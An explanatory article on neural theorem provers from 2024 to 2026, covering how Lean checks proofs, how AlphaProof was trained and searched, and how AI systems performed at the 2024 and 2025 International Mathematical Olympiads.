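# Neural theorem provers from olympiad problems to research mathematics, 2024 to 2026

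## How a computer checks a proof, and how a neural network can search for one

A neural theorem prover is an AI system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language precise enough for a small computer program to check every step. A neural network proposes a proof or its next step, and software called a proof assistant accepts or rejects it. Before mid-2024, such systems could solve some school contest problems and almost no university ones. By the end of 2026, they had earned perfect scores in contests and proved research theorems.

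Proof assistants are decades older than neural provers, and for most of that time people slowly wrote the formal proofs by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that formalizing the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. Most of the recent results use Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. It is now the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians.

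### One small theorem from start to finish

Take the claim that if P and Q both hold, then Q and P both hold. Nobody doubts it, which makes it a good place to watch the machinery. In Lean the formal statement, meaning the claim without its proof, looks like this:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p
```

The name `swap` is arbitrary. `p q : Prop` introduces two propositions, `∧` means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A user normally writes a proof by typing tactics, which are commands that change what remains to be proved. Lean displays the remaining goals after each tactic. Four tactics are enough to prove this claim.

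| Tactic | Available facts | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` |
| `intro h` | `h : p ∧ q` | `q ∧ p` |
| `apply And.intro` | `h : p ∧ q` | `q`, and separately `p` |
| `exact h.right` | `h : p ∧ q` | `p` |
| `exact h.left` | | none |

`intro h` assumes the left side of the implication and names it `h`. `And.intro` is the rule that combines proofs of two claims into a proof of both. Applying it backwards splits the goal in two. The right half of `h` then proves `q`, and the left half proves `p`.

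The tactics are not yet the proof. They are instructions for building one, as Lean's *Tactics* explains, and what they build is a single expression, the proof term. For this theorem it is the term given in Lean's *Propositions and Proofs*, wrapped in a function that takes `h` as its input:

```
fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Lean can check this expression because it treats statements as types, in the programmer's sense of a label that fixes what kind of thing an expression is. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) compares a real number ρ, which has the type "real number", to a proof that ρ < 1, which has the type "ρ < 1". Checking a proof then means checking that an expression has the right type. Here `h` has type `p ∧ q`, so `And.right h` has type `q` and `And.left h` has type `p`. `And.intro` takes those two in that order and returns an expression of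 type `q ∧ p`. The whole expression therefore turns any proof of `p ∧ q` into a proof of `q ∧ p`, as the statement requires. If the two halves were in the other order, the result would have type `p ∧ q`, and Lean would report a mismatch.

A program called the kernel does this last check. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. This narrow role matters for AI because the kernel receives only the finished term, not the tactics that produced it. It checks the term in the same way whether a mathematician chose the tactics or a neural network guessed them. The proof's length and style don't matter either, because Lean's logic treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal.

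The kernel certifies the formal statement as written. Lean's reference manual warns that it cannot certify that this is the statement somebody had in mind. Kernels have also had errors, which is one reason Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends extra tests for AI-written code.

### What a proof may cite and what it may assume

Real proofs cite known theorems rather than starting from bare logic, and in Lean most of those theorems come from Mathlib, a shared library that people write and review. According to *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026), it held 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August 2026, many of them generated automatically. About 770 people had contributed. Sixty reviewers look over new material, but only 28 of them can accept it. The library runs to about 2.5 million lines, according to Hales. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor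 (2026) estimates that it covers most of an undergraduate degree, a substantial part of graduate school and selected research topics.

A neural prover depends on Mathlib both for results it can cite instead of reproving and for proofs it can learn from. In *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) extracted about 300,000 examples from the library, each pairing a proof state with the tactic a human chose there, and used them in training AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover. Gaps in the library also limit provers. The same team left geometry out of its olympiad benchmark because Mathlib lacked what contest geometry needs.

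A user who does not yet have a proof can write `sorry` in its place. Lean accepts the theorem with a warning, and work can go on around the hole. This is how people, and now AI systems, sketch long arguments: they state the intermediate claims first, put `sorry` under each, and come back later. Behind the word sits an axiom named `sorryAx`, from which anything at all follows, so a finished proof must not depend on it. A command, `#print axioms`, lists every axiom that a theorem uses, directly or through other theorems. For ordinary finished mathematics the list should hold nothing beyond the three standard axioms, whose exact form Lean's *Axioms* sets out:

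- `propext`: if two propositions imply each other, they are equal.
- `Classical.choice`: if a type has at least one element, one may pick an element of it, even with no recipe for finding it.
- `Quot.sound`: if a relation links two objects, they become equal once one passes to the quotient, the type that lumps related objects together. This is how 1/2 and 2/4 can be the same fraction.

These axioms imply the rule that every proposition is either true or false. The theorem about P and Q can be proved without them.

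### Why checking is cheap and finding is hard

The kernel checks a proof term piece by piece, without having to find any of the steps itself. The public test site Lean Kernel Arena reports in *Test "mathlib"* that the official kernel re-checks all of Mathlib in 33.7 minutes and the fastest independent checker does so in 63 seconds. Even the official kernel therefore checks well over a hundred theorems a second.

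Finding a proof is harder than checking one. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes can be stated in Lean as the claim that for every number n there is a prime larger than n. A standard proof takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. If that prime were no larger than n, it would divide n!, and then it would also have to divide 1, which is impossible. Everything after the first step is routine, but the prover has to come up with n! + 1, which appears nowhere in the statement. Introducing it in Lean takes one short tactic, and no rule generates that tactic from the goal.

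Trying tactics blindly takes too long. Suppose a prover had only ten sensible tactics to choose from at each step and needed a proof of twenty steps. That makes 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer trying a million of them per second would take about three million years. A real prover has far more than ten choices, since a tactic can cite any theorem in Mathlib and include any expression the prover can write. The search therefore depends on good guesses about which tactics to try, which neural networks can learn to make from examples. Even then, it takes a lot of computing. Hubert and colleagues gave AlphaProof between two minutes and twelve hours of processor time per problem, and the longer searches solved over ten percentage points more of their olympiad and Putnam problems.

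The same asymmetry makes a proof assistant useful for training. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, receives a score for each, and adjusts itself so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. The score is usually the hard part, but for formal proofs it is trivial to define. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), a proof earns 1 if it passes Lean and 0 otherwise. No person has to read the proofs, so a system can learn from millions of its own attempts. A prose proof has to be graded by a person or another model, and a network trained against a fallible grader can learn to write proofs that score well even when they are wrong.

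*FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such graders are, using 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one correct proof and one plausible but broken variant. Language models had to pick the correct proof without running Lean. A model scored on a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders of presentation, so random guessing would score 25%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 59.8%, while the best specialized prover scored 24.4%, no better than guessing. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. Still, the specialized provers could write correct proofs but had little ability to recognize them, and relied on Lean's kernel to check them.

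The score is sparse, a drawback that Ulusan and colleagues also describe. An attempt that fails at the last line earns zero, the same as nonsense, and if a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the system learns nothing from it. One remedy is to score individual tactics as well as whole proofs, as *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* does. It treats any tactic that Lean processes without an error as a sound step, even if the proof is never completed, though a sound step may not bring the proof closer to completion. Another remedy is to supply many problems that are just within the system's reach, which requires a large stock of formal statements.

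### Two ways to build a prover

In a tactic-by-tactic prover, the network receives the current goals and suggests several next tactics. Lean tries each one, and the search continues from the states produced by those that succeed, as *Fix, Not Just Resample* (2026) describes. In the example above, after `intro h`, the network might suggest `exact h` and `apply And.intro`. Lean rejects `exact h` because `h` proves `p ∧ q` and the goal is `q ∧ p`. It accepts `apply And.intro`, and the search moves on to the two new goals. The attempts form a tree, in which a goal can have several alternative tactics, only one of which needs to succeed, and a tactic can create several subgoals, all of which must be proved. Because the tree grows quickly, many systems also train the network to estimate how far each state is from a finished proof, and they focus the search on the promising ones. Some also look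 up relevant Mathlib theorems at each state.

In whole-proof generation, the network reads the formal statement and writes a complete proof in one output, which Lean then checks. This is simpler to run than a tree search, and thousands of attempts can run in parallel. The network can also plan by laying out intermediate claims before it proves them. However, it writes without seeing how each step changes the goals, so one wrong lemma name can invalidate a proof whose other fifty lines are correct.

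The designs are easy to combine. When Lean rejects an attempt, it reports an error, such as a type mismatch or an unknown name, which a language model can use to repair the attempt. *Fix, Not Just Resample* examines how a prover should divide a fixed amount of time between trying new tactics and repairing rejected ones.

### Counting attempts

Because provers guess, their scores depend on how many guesses they get. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of k succeeds is

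1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a system has a p = 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k = 32 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³², or about 27.5%. With 100 attempts it is about 63%. A system that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore get a respectable score, and pass@k scores with different k are weak evidence of which system is better.

The formula applies to one problem at a time, and the problems in a benchmark vary in difficulty. Suppose the prover has a 2% chance per attempt on half of the problems in a set and no chance on the rest. A single attempt solves 1% on average, as before, but 32 attempts now solve about 24%, and no number of attempts can solve more than 50%. When a published score stops rising as k grows, the likely reason is that the prover has no chance on the remaining problems.

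Reporting the best of 32 attempts (pass@32) is fair for Lean proofs because the kernel identifies any correct one, so the user never has to look through the failures. Pass@k means much less for prose proofs, because the user has no reliable way to tell which of the k arguments is right.

### The contests and the scores before July 2024

Two human competitions are the main benchmarks. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives secondary-school students six problems over two days, three per day, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth 7 points, for a maximum of 42. About half the contestants win a medal and roughly one in twelve wins gold, so the score cutoffs change from year to year. The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition is for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. It has two three-hour sessions and twelve problems worth 10 points each, for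 a maximum of 120. In many years the median score is in the low single digits.

Both contests ask for written proofs, and human graders can give part marks for an incomplete one, whereas the kernel check is pass or fail. Unlike a contestant's score, a machine's score also depends on who translated the problem into Lean and how long the system was allowed to run.

For routine testing, researchers long relied on miniF2F, a set of 488 school contest problems with formal statements. The problems come from the IMO and easier American competitions, among others, and half of them form the test set. In 2022 and 2023, the strongest provers writing Lean proved about 40% of the test problems, typically with dozens of attempts at each, and a few results from early 2024 came closer to half. These provers mostly solved problems from the easier competitions and almost none from the IMO.

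## AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced that two of the company's systems had solved four of the six problems at that month's IMO, scoring 28 of 42 points, one point below gold. AlphaProof wrote three of the solutions in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem.

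The announcement only outlined the method, and Hubert and colleagues published the details sixteen months later. AlphaProof builds proofs one tactic at a time and is modeled on AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Proof states replace board positions, tactics replace moves, and a proof that Lean accepts counts as a win.

### The network and its first training

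AlphaProof's neural network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It takes as input the current goals and available facts, in the form Lean displays them. Its policy output generates candidate tactics, and its value output estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

In pretraining, the network learned to predict text by going through about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of public code and mathematics about fifty times. The team left out all Lean code so that the network could not memorize formal proofs of the problems it would later face. The team then fine-tuned the network on the 300,000 steps from Mathlib, which taught it Lean's syntax and how to roughly estimate proof length. Fine-tuning took about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day), and the next two stages each took thousands of times more.

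### Eighty million statements, many of them wrong

A prover needs many different problems to train on, whereas AlphaZero could start every game of Go from the same empty board. People had written far too few problems in Lean, so the team used autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language by AI. It fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to do this, starting from about 2,500 problems that experts had translated by hand.

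To improve the translator, the team gave it problems that already had a correct Lean version. A low-compute version of AlphaProof then tried to prove that the new translation was equivalent to the correct one. Translations that passed were added to the training set, which grew to about 70,000 examples. This test requires an existing correct version, so people still had to grade the translator on other problems. On 50 IMO problems, Lean experts judged 60% of its translations correct. The rate was 81.3% in algebra, 76.9% in number theory and 33.3% in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

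The team ran the translator on about a million problems, generating several versions of each, and repeated the process whenever the translator improved. This produced about 80 million formal statements and took about 100,000 TPU days. Given the error rates, a large share of the statements probably misstate the original problem.

These errors do little harm in training, because AlphaProof tries to disprove statements as well as prove them. Suppose the original problem is to show that n² + n is even for every natural number n, and the translator writes n² + n + 1 instead. The new statement is false, since n = 0 gives 1, so AlphaProof can prove its negation, and the kernel checks that proof as strictly as any other. If the translator drops a condition, the statement may become false, or it may stay true and become harder. The network can still learn from it, because it is a definite mathematical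 question. The translation needs to be faithful only when someone wants the answer to the original problem, as at the olympiad.

### Learning by proving and disproving

The main training is a reinforcement learning loop. A scheduling program, which the team calls the matchmaker, picks a statement, chooses at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove it, and sets a limit on the search. AlphaProof then searches for a proof with the current network, and only the proofs it finds go into a store of examples. The network trains on this store, so its policy comes to favor the tactics that worked and its value output better predicts how many tactics remain. One training example in ten still comes from Mathlib.

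The matchmaker concentrates on statements near the edge of what AlphaProof can do. It gives full priority to statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a statement that stays unsolved after eight attempts drops to a tenth of that priority, and one that AlphaProof has proved twelve times in a row drops to a thousandth. The matchmaker never selects disproved statements again. The limit for each attempt starts at 250 search steps and rises by 17% for each recent failure, up to 16,000, so a statement gets about 880 steps after eight failures.

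This loop took about 80,000 TPU days, or 4,000 chips running for 20 days, and made the network much better at guiding the search. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 search steps per problem. Earlier versions solved fewer, even with far longer searches.

The reward is −1 for every tactic, and the return from a state is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the proof. A state two tactics from the end therefore has a return of −2. An example is AlphaProof's proof of the second problem of the 2020 IMO, which concerns four numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d > 0 that add up to 1. The task is to show that

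(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof needed two tactics. The first cites a Mathlib theorem about weighted averages, which here implies that aᵃbᵇcᶜdᵈ is at most a² + b² + c² + d². The second calls `nlinarith`, an automatic tactic that looks for a combination of known inequalities that implies the goal. AlphaProof passed it four cubes, such as (a − b)³, as hints.

When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals, the resulting state's return is that of the hardest subgoal, the one that needs the most tactics. If one tactic produces subgoals that need 2 and 9 tactics, and another produces two that need 6 each, the uneven split has a return of −1 − 9 = −10 and the even split has −1 − 6 = −7, where the −1 counts the splitting tactic. The even split is therefore better. Summing over the subgoals would reverse the order, giving −12 for the uneven split and −13 for the even one. Hubert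 and colleagues note that their rule encourages AlphaProof to break a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

### How the search chooses a tactic

Each search step starts at the original statement and follows promising tactics down the tree until it reaches a state it has not explored. The policy proposes six tactics there, and Lean runs them. The search drops those that fail and merges those that lead to the same state. It then uses the value estimate for the new state to update the estimates along the path.

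On the way down, the search picks the tactic a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c · π(a)^(1/τ) · √N / (N(a) + 1)

Here N is the number of times the search has visited the state, N(a) is how often it chose tactic a there, and π(a) is the probability that the policy gives to a. Q(a) is the tactic's estimated value, 0.99^(T − 1), where T is the estimated number of tactics left, counting a. A tactic that finishes the proof at once has Q = 1, and Q falls by 1% for each further tactic. The rest of the formula is a bonus for tactics that the search has rarely tried. Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200 and c to 0.001 + ln((N + 3201)/3200), which is about 0.032 after 100 visits.

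Suppose the search has visited a state 100 times and has two tactics to choose from:

| | Tactic A | Tactic B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability from the policy | 50% | 1% |
| Estimated tactics left | 5 | 8 |
| Visits so far | 96 | 4 |
| Q | 0.961 | 0.932 |
| Bonus | 0.003 | 0.063 |
| Score | 0.964 | 0.995 |

A looks better, but B gets the next visit because the search has rarely visited it. If the estimates stay the same, B gets six visits in a row before A has the higher score again. If those visits reveal a short proof, B's Q rises and the search keeps visiting it.

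The policy gives A a much higher probability, but this has almost no effect on these scores because raising the probabilities to the power 1/200 turns 50% and 1% into 0.997 and 0.977. The policy matters mainly because it determines which six tactics enter the tree. The search gets six more from it only at states visited often, the first time after about 2,150 visits.

When a goal splits into several subgoals, the search favors the one that looks hardest. This saves work, since proofs of the easier subgoals are useless if the hardest one cannot be proved. Unlike a game player, AlphaProof never has to commit to a move, because Lean can restore any earlier state. Each attempt therefore keeps a single search tree and can return to any branch until it finds a proof or runs out of steps. Every finished proof then goes through the standard Lean program again, with a check that it uses only the three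 standard axioms.

### Training on variants of one problem

Some problems remain unsolved after even the longest searches, which leaves the network nothing to learn from. For these, AlphaProof uses test-time reinforcement learning, in which the network trains further on variants of a single problem while still trying to solve the original. Some variants are easy enough to solve, and what the network learns from them may help with the original.

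Gemini writes most of the variants. Its prompts include examples from a collection of 791 problems paired with variants, which illustrate the familiar strategies of simplifying a hard problem, generalizing it, proposing a lemma, or looking for an analogy. For Euclid's theorem that there is a prime above every number n, a simplification could ask only for a prime above 100. A lemma could state that no prime up to n divides n! + 1, which is the key step in the proof. An analogous problem could ask for primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

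A second program makes small systematic changes to the target's conditions and goals. Lean rejects variants that are not well-formed, and promising ones become the starting point for more, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target.

A copy of the trained network is then trained with the same reinforcement learning loop on the target and its variants until it proves the target. The copy specializes in that problem, although the team can also train on several targets together. False variants do no more harm here than in the main training. Training on variants doesn't weaken the final check, because the kernel still has to accept a proof of the original statement.

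### What more computing achieved

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on three benchmarks. They corrected faulty statements in miniF2F before testing, so their scores on it are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Their formal-imo benchmark contains 258 past IMO problems that experts translated into Lean. PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from PutnamBench, a public collection of Putnam problems in formal languages.

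| Method | Average compute per problem | miniF2F test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 50 TPU days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Test-time reinforcement learning | 500 TPU days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Even the two-minute search solved far more of the Putnam problems than the other provers in the comparison. The best of those, a model from 2025, solved 5.3%.

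Later gains required large increases in computing. On formal-imo, increasing computing time 360-fold, from two minutes to twelve hours, added 10.5 percentage points. The next hundredfold increase, with the switch to test-time reinforcement learning, added about as much, and the final tenfold increase added 4.4. On the Putnam problems, the final increase still added more than ten points.

At an average of 500 TPU days per problem, one pass of test-time reinforcement learning through the benchmark's 258 problems took about 129,000 TPU days, more than the 80,000 used in the main training loop. The twelve-hour search needed only 129 TPU days for the same set. The extra computing solved about 38 more problems, at roughly 3,400 TPU days each. Test-time reinforcement learning was therefore more like a second round of training, on the scale of the first, than like using a finished prover.

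The results also varied greatly by subject. Hubert and colleagues report that AlphaProof, with its largest computing budget, solved 75.7% of the number theory problems and 72.6% of the algebra problems in formal-imo, but only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems. Increasing the budget from smallest to largest widened the gap between number theory and combinatorics, because it raised the number theory solve rate by 37 percentage points and the combinatorics rate by nine.

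One likely reason is the training data, since the translator translated only a third of combinatorics problems correctly in the team's test. The wrong translations were still usable for training, but they may have had little in common with real contest problems. Combinatorics is also awkward to express in Lean. A question about games or arrangements that takes one sentence in English can need a page of definitions in Lean, and the proof has to work through all of them. Hubert and colleagues report no experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

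The team kept formal proofs of old contest problems out of the training data and removed similar problems from the translated set, but the pretraining text may have included ordinary written solutions to some of them. This also makes old problems a weaker test than a new olympiad, whose solutions could not have been in that text.

### The olympiad run

The team stopped the main training and froze all settings before the 2024 problems came out. Lean experts then translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Four of these required an answer as well as a proof, as in "find all numbers with this property". For each, Gemini 1.5 Pro generated 500 candidate answers, using Python to experiment. AlphaProof spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each candidate, then made full attempts to prove promising ones that survived.

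| Problem | Subject | Wrong answers refuted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 99% | Solved by AlphaProof in 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | 98% | Solved by AlphaProof in 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | No answer required | Unsolved |
| 4 | Geometry | No answer required | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 in 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Not reported | Unsolved |
| 6 | Algebra | 7% | Solved by AlphaProof in 2–3 days |

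Problem 1 shows why wrong guesses can be easy to refute. The task is to find all real numbers α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. The answer is the even integers. The guess "all integers" fails for α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3 is odd.

Problem 2 is to find all positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large n. The only answer is a = b = 1. The trick is to consider ab + 1. It divides both numbers for infinitely many n, so it must divide the constant value of the greatest common divisor, and therefore both numbers for every large n. For some of those n, aⁿ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by ab + 1. Then ab + 1 must divide b + 1, which forces a = 1, and the same argument gives b = 1. According to Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO*, a problem-by-problem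 analysis, AlphaProof's proof closely matches one of the official solutions.

Problem 6 was the hardest of the contest, and only five contestants solved it. As Chen gives it in *IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (2024), it concerns functions f from the rational numbers to themselves such that, for every x and y, at least one of two equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y).

The task is to find the smallest c such that, for every function of this kind, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. A solver has to prove that no such function gives more than two values and find one that gives exactly two, such as f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, for which f(r) + f(−r) is 0 if r is an integer and −2 otherwise.

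Refuting wrong answers was much harder here. Ruling out c = 5 requires proving that a smaller bound holds for every function of this kind, which is most of the original problem. This probably explains why AlphaProof refuted only 7% of the wrong guesses. Hubert and colleagues do not explain how AlphaProof chose 2 from the many guesses that remained.

According to Lemmata, AlphaProof's eventual proof worked through a long series of cases without proving anything general about f. A typical human solution first proves general facts about f, for instance that it never takes the same value twice. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* also calls AlphaProof's solution very brute-force. But the mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the judges, told Google DeepMind that finding "a non-obvious construction like this" was well beyond what he had thought current systems could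 do.

The proofs also looked strange. Wieser (2024) announced them in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* on the Lean community's chat server. There, Floris van Doorn, a Lean expert, pointed out that the proof of Problem 2 begins with an induction on the number 12. The substantive argument is all in the first case, and the remaining case is trivial. AlphaProof stops at the first proof it finds, so wasted steps like this stay in, and its training did not reward readability.

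AlphaProof solved neither combinatorics problem. Problem 5 is to find how many attempts a snail needs to cross a grid of hidden monsters if it plays perfectly. Stating this in Lean requires defining a strategy, which is a rule that determines the snail's next path from everything it has learned so far. The experts failed to formalize the problem on the first day. One more point would have been enough for gold, and according to Lemmata, the team thought AlphaProof might be close to an intermediate result on Problem 3 worth that point. The team let the system run for an extra day, without success.

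AlphaGeometry 2 works differently from AlphaProof and does not use Lean. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of geometry to a diagram until it can deduce nothing more. If it has not reached the goal, a language model suggests extra points to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again. The engine alone solves 16 of 50 formal problems based on the IMO geometry problems of 2000 to 2024, and the full system solves 42.

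Problem 4 of the 2024 olympiad asks for a proof that two angles add up to 180°. The first AlphaGeometry could not express linear equations between angles, but the new version could. It added a point E that created useful pairs of similar triangles, and the engine completed the proof. The correctness of this proof, which earned seven of the 28 points, therefore depends on the engine and the judges rather than on Lean's kernel.

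Gowers and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, gave all four solutions full marks under the official rules. The gold-medal threshold was 29 points, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

Hubert and colleagues describe the contest version of AlphaProof as similar to the one they later tested on benchmarks, so the two sets of results may not match exactly. When their paper appeared, Wieser (2025) started a second thread, *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*. A reader there asked why one of the paper's charts marks Problem 2 of 2024 as unsolved, although the paper prints AlphaProof's proof of it. Possible explanations for the discrepancy include the difference between versions and the role of chance in the search. Nobody had replied to the question by the end of February 2026.

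### Was it a silver medal?

AlphaProof's extra time is the more serious objection to the comparison. Contestants had nine hours for six problems, while AlphaProof took two to three days for each of the three it solved. In a thread by Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard asked whether one could claim a silver medal after spending three days on a problem. He thought the students would have solved far more problems with that much time.

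If the systems had stopped after nine hours, the contestants' limit, they would probably have scored only the seven points for geometry on the same hardware. More chips might have shortened the wait, but Hubert and colleagues do not say how many they used at the contest, so the cost is unknown. They concede that the computing time far exceeded the limit, but point out that earlier systems could typically solve only a small fraction of the easiest IMO problems. This is good evidence of progress, but the systems' 28 points are not comparable with a student's score, because students must earn their medals within the time limit.

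The human translations into Lean matter less. Hubert and colleagues say they consulted the judges, who cared mainly about whether the system could solve the problems once they were in Lean. They also compare the Lean statements to the translations that contestants receive in their own languages. The comparison is imperfect, since a contestant can understand the snail problem in a few minutes, while experts needed more than a day to express it in Lean. Myers warned in Wieser's thread that it would be easy to get the formal statement of that problem wrong.

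The team also ran its automatic translator on the contest problems as a side experiment, and it correctly translated Problems 1, 2 and 6, exactly the three that AlphaProof solved. The experts therefore added little to the score, but they did provide assurance that the statements were right. Because the translator is right only about 60% of the time, a proof alone would not have shown that AlphaProof had solved the intended problem.

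Some Lean users also wondered whether the experts had supplied the answers, because the published formal statements contained them. The experts had not, and Wieser confirmed in the thread that the original statements had a blank where the answer belonged.

Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that most academic groups could not afford training on this scale and that waiting days for a proof is impractical. They note that contest problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, whereas research often requires new ones, and that they had not shown their methods would work there. Buzzard similarly argued in 2024 that a small set of techniques suffices for every IMO problem. Kim Morrison, another Lean expert, thought that useful applications were closer. Mathematicians often think of an intermediate claim that would help with a larger problem but don't know whether it is true. A prover that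 sometimes confirms such a claim would save them time, even if nobody could read its proof.

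## The 2025 olympiad: Aristotle, Seed-Prover and the prose systems

In 2024, AlphaProof needed two to three days per problem, and people had to translate the problems into Lean first. At the July 2025 IMO, language models from two companies read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, and finished within the students' time limit. Two other companies used Lean. All four systems eventually solved the same five problems, but under different conditions.

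### Who solved what, and who checked it

| System | Proofs written in | Result | Time | Checked by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's experimental model | English | Problems 1–5, 35 points | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Three former IMO medalists | Unofficial |
| Google's Gemini Deep Think | English | Problems 1–5, 35 points | Same limit | IMO coordinators | Graded by arrangement with the IMO |
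| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Lean, except geometry | Problems 2–5 and part of 1, 30 points | Three days | Proof checkers and the IMO | Official invitation |
| Seed-Prover, extended run | Lean | Problem 1 completed | Not reported | Lean | After the deadline |
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Lean, except geometry | Problems 1–5 | Not reported | Proof checkers | No official score |

The gold threshold was 35 points. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei said the company's model worked without tools or internet access, in an announcement quoted in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025). The three graders had to agree on every score. About two months earlier, the IMO had invited OpenAI to a Lean version of the contest. The company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, team member Noam Brown explains in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO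 Gold*.

Gemini Deep Think is a mode of Google's general language model that explores several solutions in parallel. For the olympiad, Google DeepMind gave it extra training, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and general hints on approaching IMO problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe the result as officially graded and certified. The IMO confirmed that the answers were complete and correct, but did not examine the model or how it had produced them. In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a volunteer grader at the contest, objects to AI companies using the phrase "officially graded", arguing that consulting a few coordinators is very different from grading through channels that all the officials endorse.

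*Seed-Prover* (Chen, Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says in its abstract that ByteDance's systems took part in the contest and fully proved five problems. The body of the paper explains that the IMO wanted all proofs by July 18 and that the team finished Problem 1 after that date. The company's announcement gives the certified score as 30 points, a silver medal, including two of the seven points for Problem 1 (ByteDance Seed, 2025).

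The startup Harmonic published its proofs on July 28. Its announcement, *Aristotle Achieves Gold Medal-Level Performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad*, stresses that nobody had to check them by hand. Harmonic itself rated the result as gold-medal level, since a student with five complete solutions would have won gold.

These differences in conditions can change a score greatly. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would also do better with several days per problem, questions rewritten in a convenient form, or a team leader who submits only the best of six attempts. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, said that it could not validate the companies' methods, their computing or whether humans had helped. The mathematician Emily Riehl quotes that statement in her Scientific American essay, *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, and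 adds that the Lean systems needed days.

### How Aristotle builds a proof

People translated each problem statement into Lean for Aristotle. If the problem asked for an unknown value, a language model with programming tools first proposed answers. When Meiburg (2025) posted the proofs in *Harmonic*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server, Joseph Myers asked whether the system had received the problems with the answers already filled in. It had, but the answers came from a model. Achim, Best, Bietti and colleagues (2025), in *Aristotle*, describe what happens next:

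1. A language model writes an informal proof of the theorem.
2. It reorganizes that proof into lemmas, which are intermediate claims that build on one another and have very short proofs.
3. It translates the statements of the lemmas into Lean, without their proofs.
4. Lean reports errors in those statements, and the model corrects them.
5. A search program tries to prove each lemma and then the theorem, using the lemmas it has already proved.
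6. If the theorem is still open, the model gets the list back with each lemma marked as proved or unproved, and writes new lemmas.

Mistakes in the first four steps waste time but cannot make the final result wrong, since the kernel checks a proof of the statement that people wrote. Aristotle made such a mistake on Problem 4, which concerns sequences in which each term is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. One of its informal proofs included the claim that once such a sequence drops, it keeps strictly decreasing and must therefore become constant. This is wrong because a strictly decreasing sequence is never constant and one drop does not guarantee another. Aristotle repaired the error while turning the argument into Lean and kept the main ideas.

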